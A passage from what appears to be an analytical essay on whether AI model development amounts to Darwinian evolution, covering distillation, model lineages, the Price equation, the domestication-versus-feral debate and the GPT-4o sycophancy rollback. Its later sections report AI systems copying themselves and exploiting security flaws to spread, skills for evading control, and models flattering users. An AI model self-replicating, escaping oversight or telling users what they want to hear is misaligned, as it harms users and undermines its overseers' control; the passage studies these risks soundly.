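These losses shrink so quickly that, when n is 100, the total never exceeds about 0.7 percent, no matter how many generations follow. Vo and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 in which keeping real data alongside synthetic data prevented collapse. Developers generally train on such mixtures. People wrote most of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and several models generated its synthetic text. Collapse remains a danger in closed loops, where a model learns almost entirely from its own output.

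Model collapse and subliminal learning are separate effects. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that a student can take on a teacher's trait without performing any worse, and that the trait comes from outside the loop because someone put it into the teacher. The review also describes subliminal learning as a single step between models with a common origin. The ten-generation chains and the results across model families have made that description out of date.

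### Family trees

Inheritance outside the laboratory can be traced on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, because people who upload a modified model usually name the one they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to build family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, and only two of those, both fine-tuned models, had children of their own. Most of the other sixteen were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory and rarely have descendants.

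Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would give the opposite result. If every child differs from its parent by an independent change of average squared size v, the average squared distance is v between parent and child and 2v between siblings. For siblings to be closer, the children must also share a change. If that change has squared size s, the squared distance from parent to child becomes s + v and the one between siblings stays 2v, so siblings are closer when s is larger than v. The changes therefore had a direction, which Laufer and colleagues confirmed for individual traits. Licenses differed between parent and child in 15 percent of cases, mostly moving from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's license. Lists of supported languages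 shrank toward English.

Laufer and colleagues use "DNA" to mean a model's metadata, the labels for license, language, task and so on that accompany its files. People and software write these labels, and about 30 percent of the derived models had documentation labeled as automatically generated. Two sibling models may therefore look alike only because their makers used the same upload tool. The family trees are good evidence of which models descend from which, and that some have more offspring than others, but they don't show how much of a parent's behavior its descendants keep.

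### Transfer between companies

Developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, sometimes without permission. Bacteria similarly pick up genes from unrelated neighbors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same statement, Anthropic described distillation as a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models. It later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

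In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the charge official. It names six Chinese companies and in several cases links a parent model to its offspring, such as Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to Kimi K2. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation the same month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

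The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and some of the advisory's claims need qualification. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so GPT-5 could have influenced only later versions. The advisory also calls distillation the core of these companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Not every company takes part. In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

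If the advisory is broadly right, Olmo 3 would descend in part from OpenAI's models through DeepSeek R1, which wrote some of the worked answers that Olmo 3 imitated. Olmo 3's developers would not have chosen that inheritance. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. Tang and Yen's results partly fit that warning, since students picked up a general attitude to harm more reliably than the habit of refusing harmful requests. A teacher's owner can also influence what passes on. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the student gains less from them.

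### What reproduces

In biology, the thing that is copied is often different from the thing that lives or dies, as when bodies compete but genes are passed on. For AI models, the copied unit could be the weights, the training recipe or the whole lineage. Olmo 3 is a useful test case because it started from random weights but learned partly from OLMo 2's text.

If weights are the unit of inheritance, Olmo 3 does not descend from OLMo 2, because it received none of OLMo 2's weights. That answer is right for some purposes, but it leaves out the exercises that OLMo 2 wrote. Tang and Yen's student models also show that a model can resemble a teacher whose weights it does not share. Weights are a much better unit in post-training and in the fine-tuned families on Hugging Face, where developers copy them directly.

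Treating the recipe as the genome handles the test case better. Olmo 3's recipe is an edited version of OLMo 2's, with most of the hyperparameters and some of the data unchanged. The trained model is then the organism, which matches Dalla Riva's description of gradient descent as development. The recipe can play this role even though engineers copy it, since the test-tube RNA that Lewontin cites as an example also needed an enzyme to copy it. It differs greatly from genes, however, in that a trained model can write part of it. A recipe includes its data mixture, so when OLMo 2 wrote exercises for Olmo 3, the organism wrote part of its offspring's genome. Acquired traits can enter the recipe this way, which makes it a Lamarckian unit as well.

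A lineage passes the test by definition, because the term already covers weights, outputs and recipes. But a lineage is a record of descent, and it multiplies only when one of its members has more than one successor. It is also seldom a single line. Olmo 3 learned from at least five earlier models, and Vo and colleagues point out that real training ecosystems need not be chains. Nobody knows whether hidden traits from several ancestors dilute or reinforce one another when one student inherits them.

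The best choice of unit therefore changes during development, from the recipe between pretraining runs to the weights during post-training. A trait that arose from a lucky seed in pretraining survives only if developers keep copying the weights from that run, or if the model writes or selects enough of its successor's data for the successor to learn the trait.

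## Whether variation, choice and inheritance add up to evolution

Variation, choice and inheritance all occur in the outer loop, but often at different stages. The Olmo team's small trial models varied a great deal, but the team carried forward only a recipe from them. Later models did inherit the weights of the main pretraining run, but there were no competing runs to choose from. For natural selection to operate, the same traits have to vary, affect which models developers build on, and reappear in the models they build. Post-training comes closest to meeting these conditions, because developers compare several full-size candidates and copy the weights of the best one. Because people choose the models, the process looks more like breeding than evolution in the wild.

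### Dalla Riva's argument

Dalla Riva looks for evolution among whole trained models. He treats each model as an organism that reproduces through fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training, and mutates when developers change the architecture, the data or the post-training. The trait he tracks is which situations a model distinguishes in its predictions. For example, a model does not distinguish a valid program from a broken one if it predicts the same next tokens after both.

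He argues that a set of lineages is a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, recipe or dataset.
2. Lineages differ in the trait, and the differences come from changes that descendants inherit.
3. The better developers expect a lineage to perform in use, the more likely they are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
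4. The performance that counts is that of the whole model across its tasks.

These are Lewontin's three conditions for evolution with some detail added, so the conclusion follows easily from them. Whether developers meet them is an empirical question.

Inheritance is the easiest of the three to establish, since post-training starts from copied weights and Olmo 3's recipe was an edited version of OLMo 2's. Training runs also vary, but much of that variation is never passed on to later models. For example, a small trial model may have a habit that came from its random seed and that no later model inherits.

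The link between a model's performance and its descendants is looser. A company usually builds its next model on its own last one, even when a rival's is better. People seldom build on quantized copies, however well those copies perform. Price, license terms and legal access also affect who uses which model as a teacher. Still, Dalla Riva requires only that better performance raise the odds of having descendants, and it probably does. The Olmo team, for instance, got its worked answers from strong reasoning models made by other companies.

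Developers judge whole models when they decide what to release. Earlier in a project they often judge one ability at a time, as the Olmo team did when it tested sources of mathematics text in short runs. At that stage they are choosing among data sources more than among models.

Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to predict where such a population is heading. Each lineage's chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness, and its fitness must not depend on which other lineages exist. The standard of success must stay roughly the same, and the odds of each mutation must depend only on the parent's present state. Commercial AI breaks at least two of these assumptions, because a model loses customers when a better one appears and developers replace benchmarks once models have solved them. Dalla Riva offers the theory as a source of hypotheses and controlled experiments, and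 considers its assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market.

### A population of recipes

He built such a laboratory population from very small language models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that puts nearly every expression in brackets, which must balance. The inherited trait was a single number in the training recipe, α, which set how much of the training code kept its brackets. At α = 0, the models were trained on the same code with every bracket removed. The test measured how much better a trained model predicted correct code than code with its brackets shuffled. The training data did not label code as balanced or unbalanced.

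Models trained at α = 0 could not distinguish the two, scoring −0.002. The score was 0.46 at α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 1. Dalla Riva then let the recipes reproduce, with a higher chance for those whose models scored better. Over 25 generations the average α rose unevenly but clearly, from 0.47 to 0.89. In a second version, which did mark code as balanced or unbalanced during training, the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

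Gradient descent could not have produced this change, because α is fixed before a run starts. Selection altered the recipes even though each model learned only to predict the next token. The selection pressure was fairly weak, because more than half of the benefit comes from the first tenth of α, and the population started well above that, where further increases add little.

The experiment cannot show that real developers meet the conditions for evolution, because Dalla Riva programmed the inheritance and the choice of parents himself. He also picked a convenient trait, one where more is always better. If extra training of some kind improved the score only up to a point, or taught the models to exploit the test, selection would not keep moving the models in the direction he wanted.

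### The Price equation with four runs

The Price equation, which Frank used to compare learning with selection, can separate the effect of choosing a parent from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Suppose a developer does four training runs and finds that the resulting models flatter the user 10, 12, 14 and 20 percent of the time. The developer uses the last model as the teacher for all four models in the next generation, and these flatter the user 17 percent of the time.

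Let z be a run's rate of flattery, w the number of its successors, and Δz the difference between its successors' rate and its own. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ mean w + mean of (w × Δz) ÷ mean w

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when runs that flatter more also have more successors.

| Run | Flattery, z | Successors, w | w × z | Δz | w × Δz |
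|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 80 | −3 | −12 |
| Average | 14 | 1 | 20 | | −3 |

The covariance is 20 − 1 × 14 = 6, so choosing the fourth run contributes +6 points. Transmission contributes −3, because the successors flatter less than their teacher. The total of +3 raises the average from 14 to 17 percent. Dalla Riva uses the same selection term for α. The average α among the chosen parents exceeds the population average by the covariance of fitness and α, divided by mean fitness.

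Breeders divide the total change by the selection term to get the *realized heritability*, which here is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The teacher was 6 points above average and its successors are 3 points above that old average, so they seem to have kept half of the teacher's difference from the average. But several quite different processes would give the same number.

| What happened | Expected rate if the developer retests the teacher | Expected rate in successors of the 10 percent run |
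|---|---|---|
| Imitation passes on half of any departure from the average | 20% | 12% |
| The scores were half luck, and imitation passes on all of the real difference | 17% | 12% |
| Nothing passes on, and a new recipe raised every successor by 3 points | 20% | 17% |
| Everything passes on, and a new recipe lowered every successor by 3 points | 20% | 7% |

A developer who distills only the winning run and never retests it cannot tell these apart. Also training a few students from a low-scoring run would settle most of the question. Tang and Yen did this when they compared students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. With one teacher and four students, chance alone could also move the result by a few points.

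The +6 also doesn't show why the developer chose the fourth run. The developer may have wanted a flattering model or may have picked the run for its coding score. A random choice would also give +6 one time in four. If all four successors really flatter at exactly 17 percent, the next selection term is zero whichever one the developer chooses. Selection can't increase flattery again until new seeds, data or recipes make the models differ.

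### Godfrey-Smith's criteria

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a process can meet them well or barely. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places populations along several scales. The clearest cases of evolution have accurate but imperfect copying, plenty of variation, and success that depends on an individual's own traits rather than on accident. They also have a smooth fitness landscape, meaning that a small change in a trait usually makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve step by step. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies these scales to AI.

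Many real processes only partly meet the conditions for evolution. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate. The methods developers use to produce candidates also fall short, and they differ in which conditions they fail to meet fully.

| | Fidelity of copying | Supply of variation | Smoothness of the landscape | Success due to the model's own traits |
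|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Exact if developers copy the weights, none if they keep only the recipe | Unlimited in principle, expensive at full size | Low | High for large differences, low for close scores |
| Checkpoints | Exact | Small late in pretraining, larger in reinforcement learning | High, with occasional jumps | Low late in pretraining, higher in reinforcement learning |
| Recipe searches | Exact for the recipe, variable for the resulting model | Large and mostly directed | Fairly high | Fairly high if results on small models carry over |
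| Distillation | Partial | Moderate | Uneven | Mixed, since access and price also matter |

Plant and animal cells copy DNA very accurately, generally making no more than one error per ten billion letters per generation, according to figures that Boudry and Friederich cite. Copying a checkpoint normally introduces no errors, but the developer then trains the copy further, which makes it differ from its parent. Distillation is much less faithful, especially in the first generation, as Vo and colleagues found with chains of models with a preference for owls.

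Seeds have the most rugged landscape. Of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three consecutive seeds, the middle one did much worse than the other two, so a developer who finds a good seed learns nothing about which to try next. Similar recipes, however, tend to give similar models. Otherwise the Olmo team could not have fitted equations to the results of its data blends, and Reflection could not have extrapolated a learning rate. Neighboring checkpoints are also alike, except when a run begins to exploit its reward. Distillation is harder to predict, since some preferences pass to students easily and others hardly at all.

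Whether a model succeeds because of its own traits depends partly on how well the test distinguishes the candidates, as with the two sizes of BERT. A teacher model may also have many students because its price is low or its license is permissive.

Recipe searches score highest on these four scales taken together, but they also have the most human direction. Boudry and Friederich treat human direction as the most important scale. Engineers partly understand what a change will do, so they can make larger changes at once than organisms do. They also decide what counts as success, which Boudry and Friederich think matters even more than who designs the variants.

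### Small populations and few generations

In a large population, accidents of survival mostly cancel out, but a developer who builds on one model has a breeding population of one. Suppose the developer trains four candidates and keeps the one that codes best. Coding ability rises by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. Traits unrelated to coding change too, because the chosen model's value for each is typically about one standard deviation above or below the average. In one round, chance therefore changes these traits about as much as selection changes coding ability.

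Over many rounds, choice changes a trait more than chance does because it always pushes in the same direction. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the coding score, each round of choice raises it by about 0.31 standard deviations on average, while chance moves it by about 1 standard deviation in either direction. If every round starts from the last winner and produces fresh variation of the same size, the effect of choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number, so the two become equal after about ten rounds.

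Ten rounds are a lot for full-size models. A trait that differs between a company's last two models could easily have changed by chance, even if the company's tests slightly favor it. Automated loops can go through ten rounds quickly, as EvoHeir did, and Dalla Riva's recipes went through 25. Chance also averages out across many companies that independently apply the same pressure, so a trait that rises in all their models at once is better evidence of selection than one that rises in a single line of models.

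Having few generations also limits what selection can build. Under the bit limit, ten rounds of selection can spread a complex motive that training already produces in some candidates, but they cannot create one from scratch.

### Borrowing across lineages

Companies' model lineages are not really independent, because developers copy one another's methods, train on one another's outputs and hire one another's staff. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes the lines of descent so much that natural selection can no longer act on them effectively. Dalla Riva considers it mostly harmless, arguing that borrowing and directed engineering speed up the evolutionary search and that the serious failures are those that change its target, such as a shift in what users want.

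The four runs from the Price example show why they can disagree. Suppose the runs belong to four companies, each of which builds one successor. The three trailing companies borrow from the leader, and each of their new models moves halfway toward the leader's rate of 20 percent. The new rates are 15, 16, 17 and 20 percent, and the average is again 17. If each company's old model counts as the only parent of its new one, every old model has one offspring, so selection contributes nothing and the whole 3-point rise comes from transmission. If the leader's old model instead counts as half a parent of each borrower's new model, it has 2.5 offspring and the other old models have half of one each, so the whole rise comes from selection.

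Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone tracing a harmful trait should count every teacher as a parent, because the trait can arrive through any of them. Someone asking whether companies with safer models drive out the rest should count companies, and heavy borrowing would make selection among them weak.

Evolution in nature continues despite borrowing. Bacteria exchange genes constantly and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. But an organism has to wait for a useful gene to turn up. An article that Stuff republished describes a more efficient process for AI, in which a language model predicts what functions it needs to replicate and survive, then finds code that provides them.

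### Hendrycks and the reply from domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution tends to make AI systems dangerous. Boudry and Friederich present his argument as having two premises. The first is that competition between companies and between states will subject AI systems to natural selection, since many systems will exist, they will differ in fitness, and people will copy the features of the successful ones. The second is that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between individuals who can repay one another, and Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI systems would be in such circumstances with humans. He expects the successful systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. He also expects the change to be fast, because AI generations can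 be very short.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection between his premises. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover selection by a dog breeder as well as by a hard winter. The tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, in which whatever survives and reproduces becomes more common. When a breeder selects, which animals reproduce depends on what the breeder wants. Over generations, people bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

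Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI models are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, and the copies varied, they would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

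They claim only that competition under human control doesn't favor selfishness by default, not that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. As evidence for their claim, they cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Airlines had to care about safety because customers did, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

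The comparison with aviation depends on people being able to see the failures. A crash is public, investigators trace its cause, and passengers can avoid the airline. Selection by customers is much less effective against a fault that rarely appears or that nobody can trace to a particular model. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is more opaque than an airplane and has far more uses, which makes it harder to regulate. They answer that breeders were in the same position for most of history, because they bred plants and animals without knowing about DNA. The results sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

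### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists joined the debate in April 2026, when the journal PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral systems.

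The biologists worry more about the breeder's role. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield or coat color, which didn't weaken their control over the animals. Developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A system also doesn't need superior intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates mammals.

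The summary also warns that any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing would favor those best able to evade it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The biologists therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a shorter version as a commentary. A magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), accepts that debates about AI should take Darwin more seriously but places the danger further in the future than the biologists do.

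Müller and his coauthors argue that when anyone can download a model's weights, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, so the process resembles ecology more than breeding. Boudry replies that traditional crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders. He suggests that having many breeders may even be reassuring, because they want different things and so are unlikely to converge on one dangerous type. This argument works for traits on which tastes differ, but less well for traits that help with almost any job, such as persistence or skill at getting around obstacles, which most breeders would favor for their own reasons.

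They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps an archive of the results. The biologists see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs competed for memory and processing time without any goal set by people. Tierra's programs evolved into parasites, and later into parasites of those parasites. Boudry is right about who sets the criteria. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, as in EvoHeir and CoEvo-RSI, software performs every step, but survival depends on a test that people designed.

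Boudry also denies that greater ability leads to a loss of control. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any human player and are no harder to switch off. But a chess program can only make chess moves. Developers now select models for succeeding at long tasks with access to computers and networks, and some of the skills involved, such as finding passwords or working around restrictions, are ones a system would need to escape control. The chess example shows that ability in general doesn't weaken control, but these particular abilities still might.

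### What breeders can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the commentary in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They mainly argue that breeders of complex AI systems will inevitably judge them by their *phenotype*, or outward behavior, and that such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that all breeding worked this way until recently.

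Both points are sound, but the history of breeding is less comforting than Boudry suggests. Suppose one candidate fails catastrophically once in a million requests and another once in ten million. A developer who tests each on 10,000 requests has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure from the worse one. Without a failure, the test gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer candidate, so the developer chooses on other qualities and selection does nothing to reduce the fault. A dog that bites once in a million encounters will probably never bite anyone, but a model with the same failure rate that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day, because every copy has the same weights.

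Müller and his coauthors go too far, however, in calling outward evaluation inevitable. AI developers can inspect a model's weights and internal activity in far more detail than traditional breeders could inspect a genome. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden preference of nearly every student model from its weights alone. Those were simple traits that the researchers had planted, and finding an unknown fault in a large commercial model would be much harder. Developers' ability to see inside models is still limited, but it may improve with better tools.

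Müller and colleagues also argue in their reply that the ecosystem scenario is closer than Boudry thinks. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which the systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies on other machines. They grant that evolution didn't produce this ability. Copying alone would not amount to evolution, because the copies would have to start varying and pass on their variations before selection could act. Identical copies are like the computer viruses that Boudry and Friederich class as marginal cases. An agent that can fine-tune its own copies or rewrite their instructions could supply the variation.

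Boudry and his critics disagree less about what would happen next than their tone suggests. Like them, Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and his coauthors argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst of them without waiting for certainty. Boudry objects that people who take this kind of precaution ignore the benefits lost by forgoing a technology, and he cites the harm caused by opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice.

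Boudry's deepest disagreement is about deception. He counts the false eyes on a moth's wings as deception, even though the moth intends nothing, because the genes behind them spread by fooling predators. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. That is doubtful wherever user ratings or conversations feed into the choice of the next model. If a model earns better ratings by telling people what they want to hear, and the developer builds on it for that reason, the habit spreads because it works. By Boudry's standard, that would be deception even if the model has no desire to survive.

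Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to make the dispute easier to settle. They would have assessors check whether an AI system has five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or learned weights persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting itself, fine-tuning or merging models.
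- Some pressure, such as rewards, benchmarks or market success, favors certain variants.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

A self-improving system in a laboratory may have the middle three while people still control copying and outside access. Rana and Singh would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, merged models and reward models. Such records would also help with the simpler problem in the Price example, because an investigator who knows which models taught which, and how often each showed a trait, can begin to tell inheritance from luck or a change in the training recipe.

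Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* describes *unconscious selection* as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A farmer who keeps the best animals each year can transform a breed without planning to. AI developers who keep the models with the best scores may do the same, even if they have full control of reproduction.

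## What traits the choice favors

Predicting which traits unconscious selection will spread means separating those that get a model chosen from those that merely come along with it.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference with a child's toy in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. Disks with holes divide a tube into levels, and the holes get smaller toward the bottom. The balls inside come in several sizes, each with its own color, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size is what gets a ball through the holes. A small ball painted red would still fall through, while a large green one would get stuck.

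A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest score on a coding benchmark selects for whatever raised the score. That may be programming skill, familiarity with the question format, copies of the test in the training data, or luck. If the score came from memorized answers, the developer did not select for skill, even if the chosen checkpoint has it. The checkpoint's other traits, such as its politeness, pass on with its weights even if they had no effect on the score.

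The covariance in the Price equation measures only how closely a trait is associated with being selected, so it could not show why the most flattering of the four runs won. The developer could test whether flattery helped by rewriting the winner's answers without it and grading them again. If the score falls, the flattery had helped raise it, and the developer needs a better test. If the score stays the same but flattering runs keep winning, the recipe probably produces skill and flattery together, so the recipe has to change. If the two coincided by chance, later rounds are as likely to reduce the flattery as to increase it.

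A test that rewards two traits can shift from one to the other without anyone changing it. Suppose that

score = skill + 0.5 × flattery

and that the two traits vary independently among candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the best of four then raises skill by 0.92 on average and flattery by 0.46. Now suppose that earlier tests have removed the weak candidates, so that skill varies with a standard deviation of only 0.25. The same choice now raises skill by 0.12 and flattery by 0.92. Once the finalists are about equally able, a minor preference for flattery decides most of the outcome.

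### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. This behavior is usually called sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff normally test many small changes separately and then combine them into one updated model. The sycophantic update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers working on the update made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to the handful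 that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and staff compare the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good scores and satisfied users, and they released HH. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call".

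The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

| Step | What it measured | Probable effect on sycophancy |
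|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Several rewards, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Increased it |
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, safety | Little, since none tracked it |
| A/B tests | Which answers users preferred, and whether they came back | Favored it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Counted against it, but managers overruled them |

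Reward training made HH sycophantic. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Gradient descent would have made HH sycophantic even if it had been the only candidate.

Training had to produce a habit of flattery before choosing among candidates could favor it. The A/B tests probably favored it, because people who give flattering answers a thumbs-up are likely to prefer them in a comparison too. In Sober's terms, that would be selection for flattery. The reward and the final test both relied on users' approval. A test can catch a mistake in the reward only if it measures something else, and only the expert testers did that here.

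Neither account reports how sycophantic the other finalists were, so the size of the choice's effect is unknown. Picking another finalist would have changed little if they had all trained on the same ratings, but the A/B tests mattered a great deal if HH was unusually sycophantic. The earlier screening may have strengthened the selection for sycophancy by leaving finalists of similar ability, as in the example of skill and flattery.

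The replacement for HH is a clearer case of sycophancy being selected. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so it kept GG despite the sycophancy.

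OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also planned to revise its training techniques, so the remedies covered both training and the choice of which models to release.

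GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. As long as models are chosen partly by whether users return each day, any trait that brings people back has an advantage. A sycophancy test removes that advantage only for the kinds of flattery it can detect.

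### Retraining on outputs that people prefer

People also select among a single model's outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and a model that trains on them inherits some of the users' taste. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this selection and training are repeated.

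They give each output a reward r that represents how much people like it, and assume that people pick an output with probability proportional to e^r. If people choose from a very large set, and the new model reproduces the chosen outputs in exact proportion, then

new share = old share × e^r ÷ average of e^r

This is a version of the replicator equation with separate generations, so it can't produce an output that the old model never gave. When people choose among only K outputs, the multiplying factor is milder and always less than K.

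Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and people who see both prefer A two times out of three. Then e^r is 2 for A and 1 for B, up to a common factor. If people always compare two answers drawn from the model, A's share p changes to

new p = p × (1 + (1 − p) ÷ 3)

The last column of the table shows the same process when half of each round's training data comes from the original, evenly divided answers.

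| Rounds | A's share, people choose from two | A's share, people choose from very many | A's share, people choose from two and half the data is original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 97.0% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 58.1% |

Without original data, even a mild preference eventually leads the model to produce almost only what people prefer. When people choose between two outputs, the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises from 1.5 to 1.98 in ten rounds, and its variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. Each round raises the average at least in proportion to the remaining variance, so the average stops rising only when people like all the model's outputs equally. The model keeps variety only among outputs that tie for the highest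 reward.

Repeated retraining on outputs that people choose is related to ordinary preference training, which maximizes reward but penalizes the model for departing from its starting point. When people choose from very large sets, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as preference training with a penalty of strength 1/t. The effective penalty therefore weakens with each round, even if nobody changes a setting.

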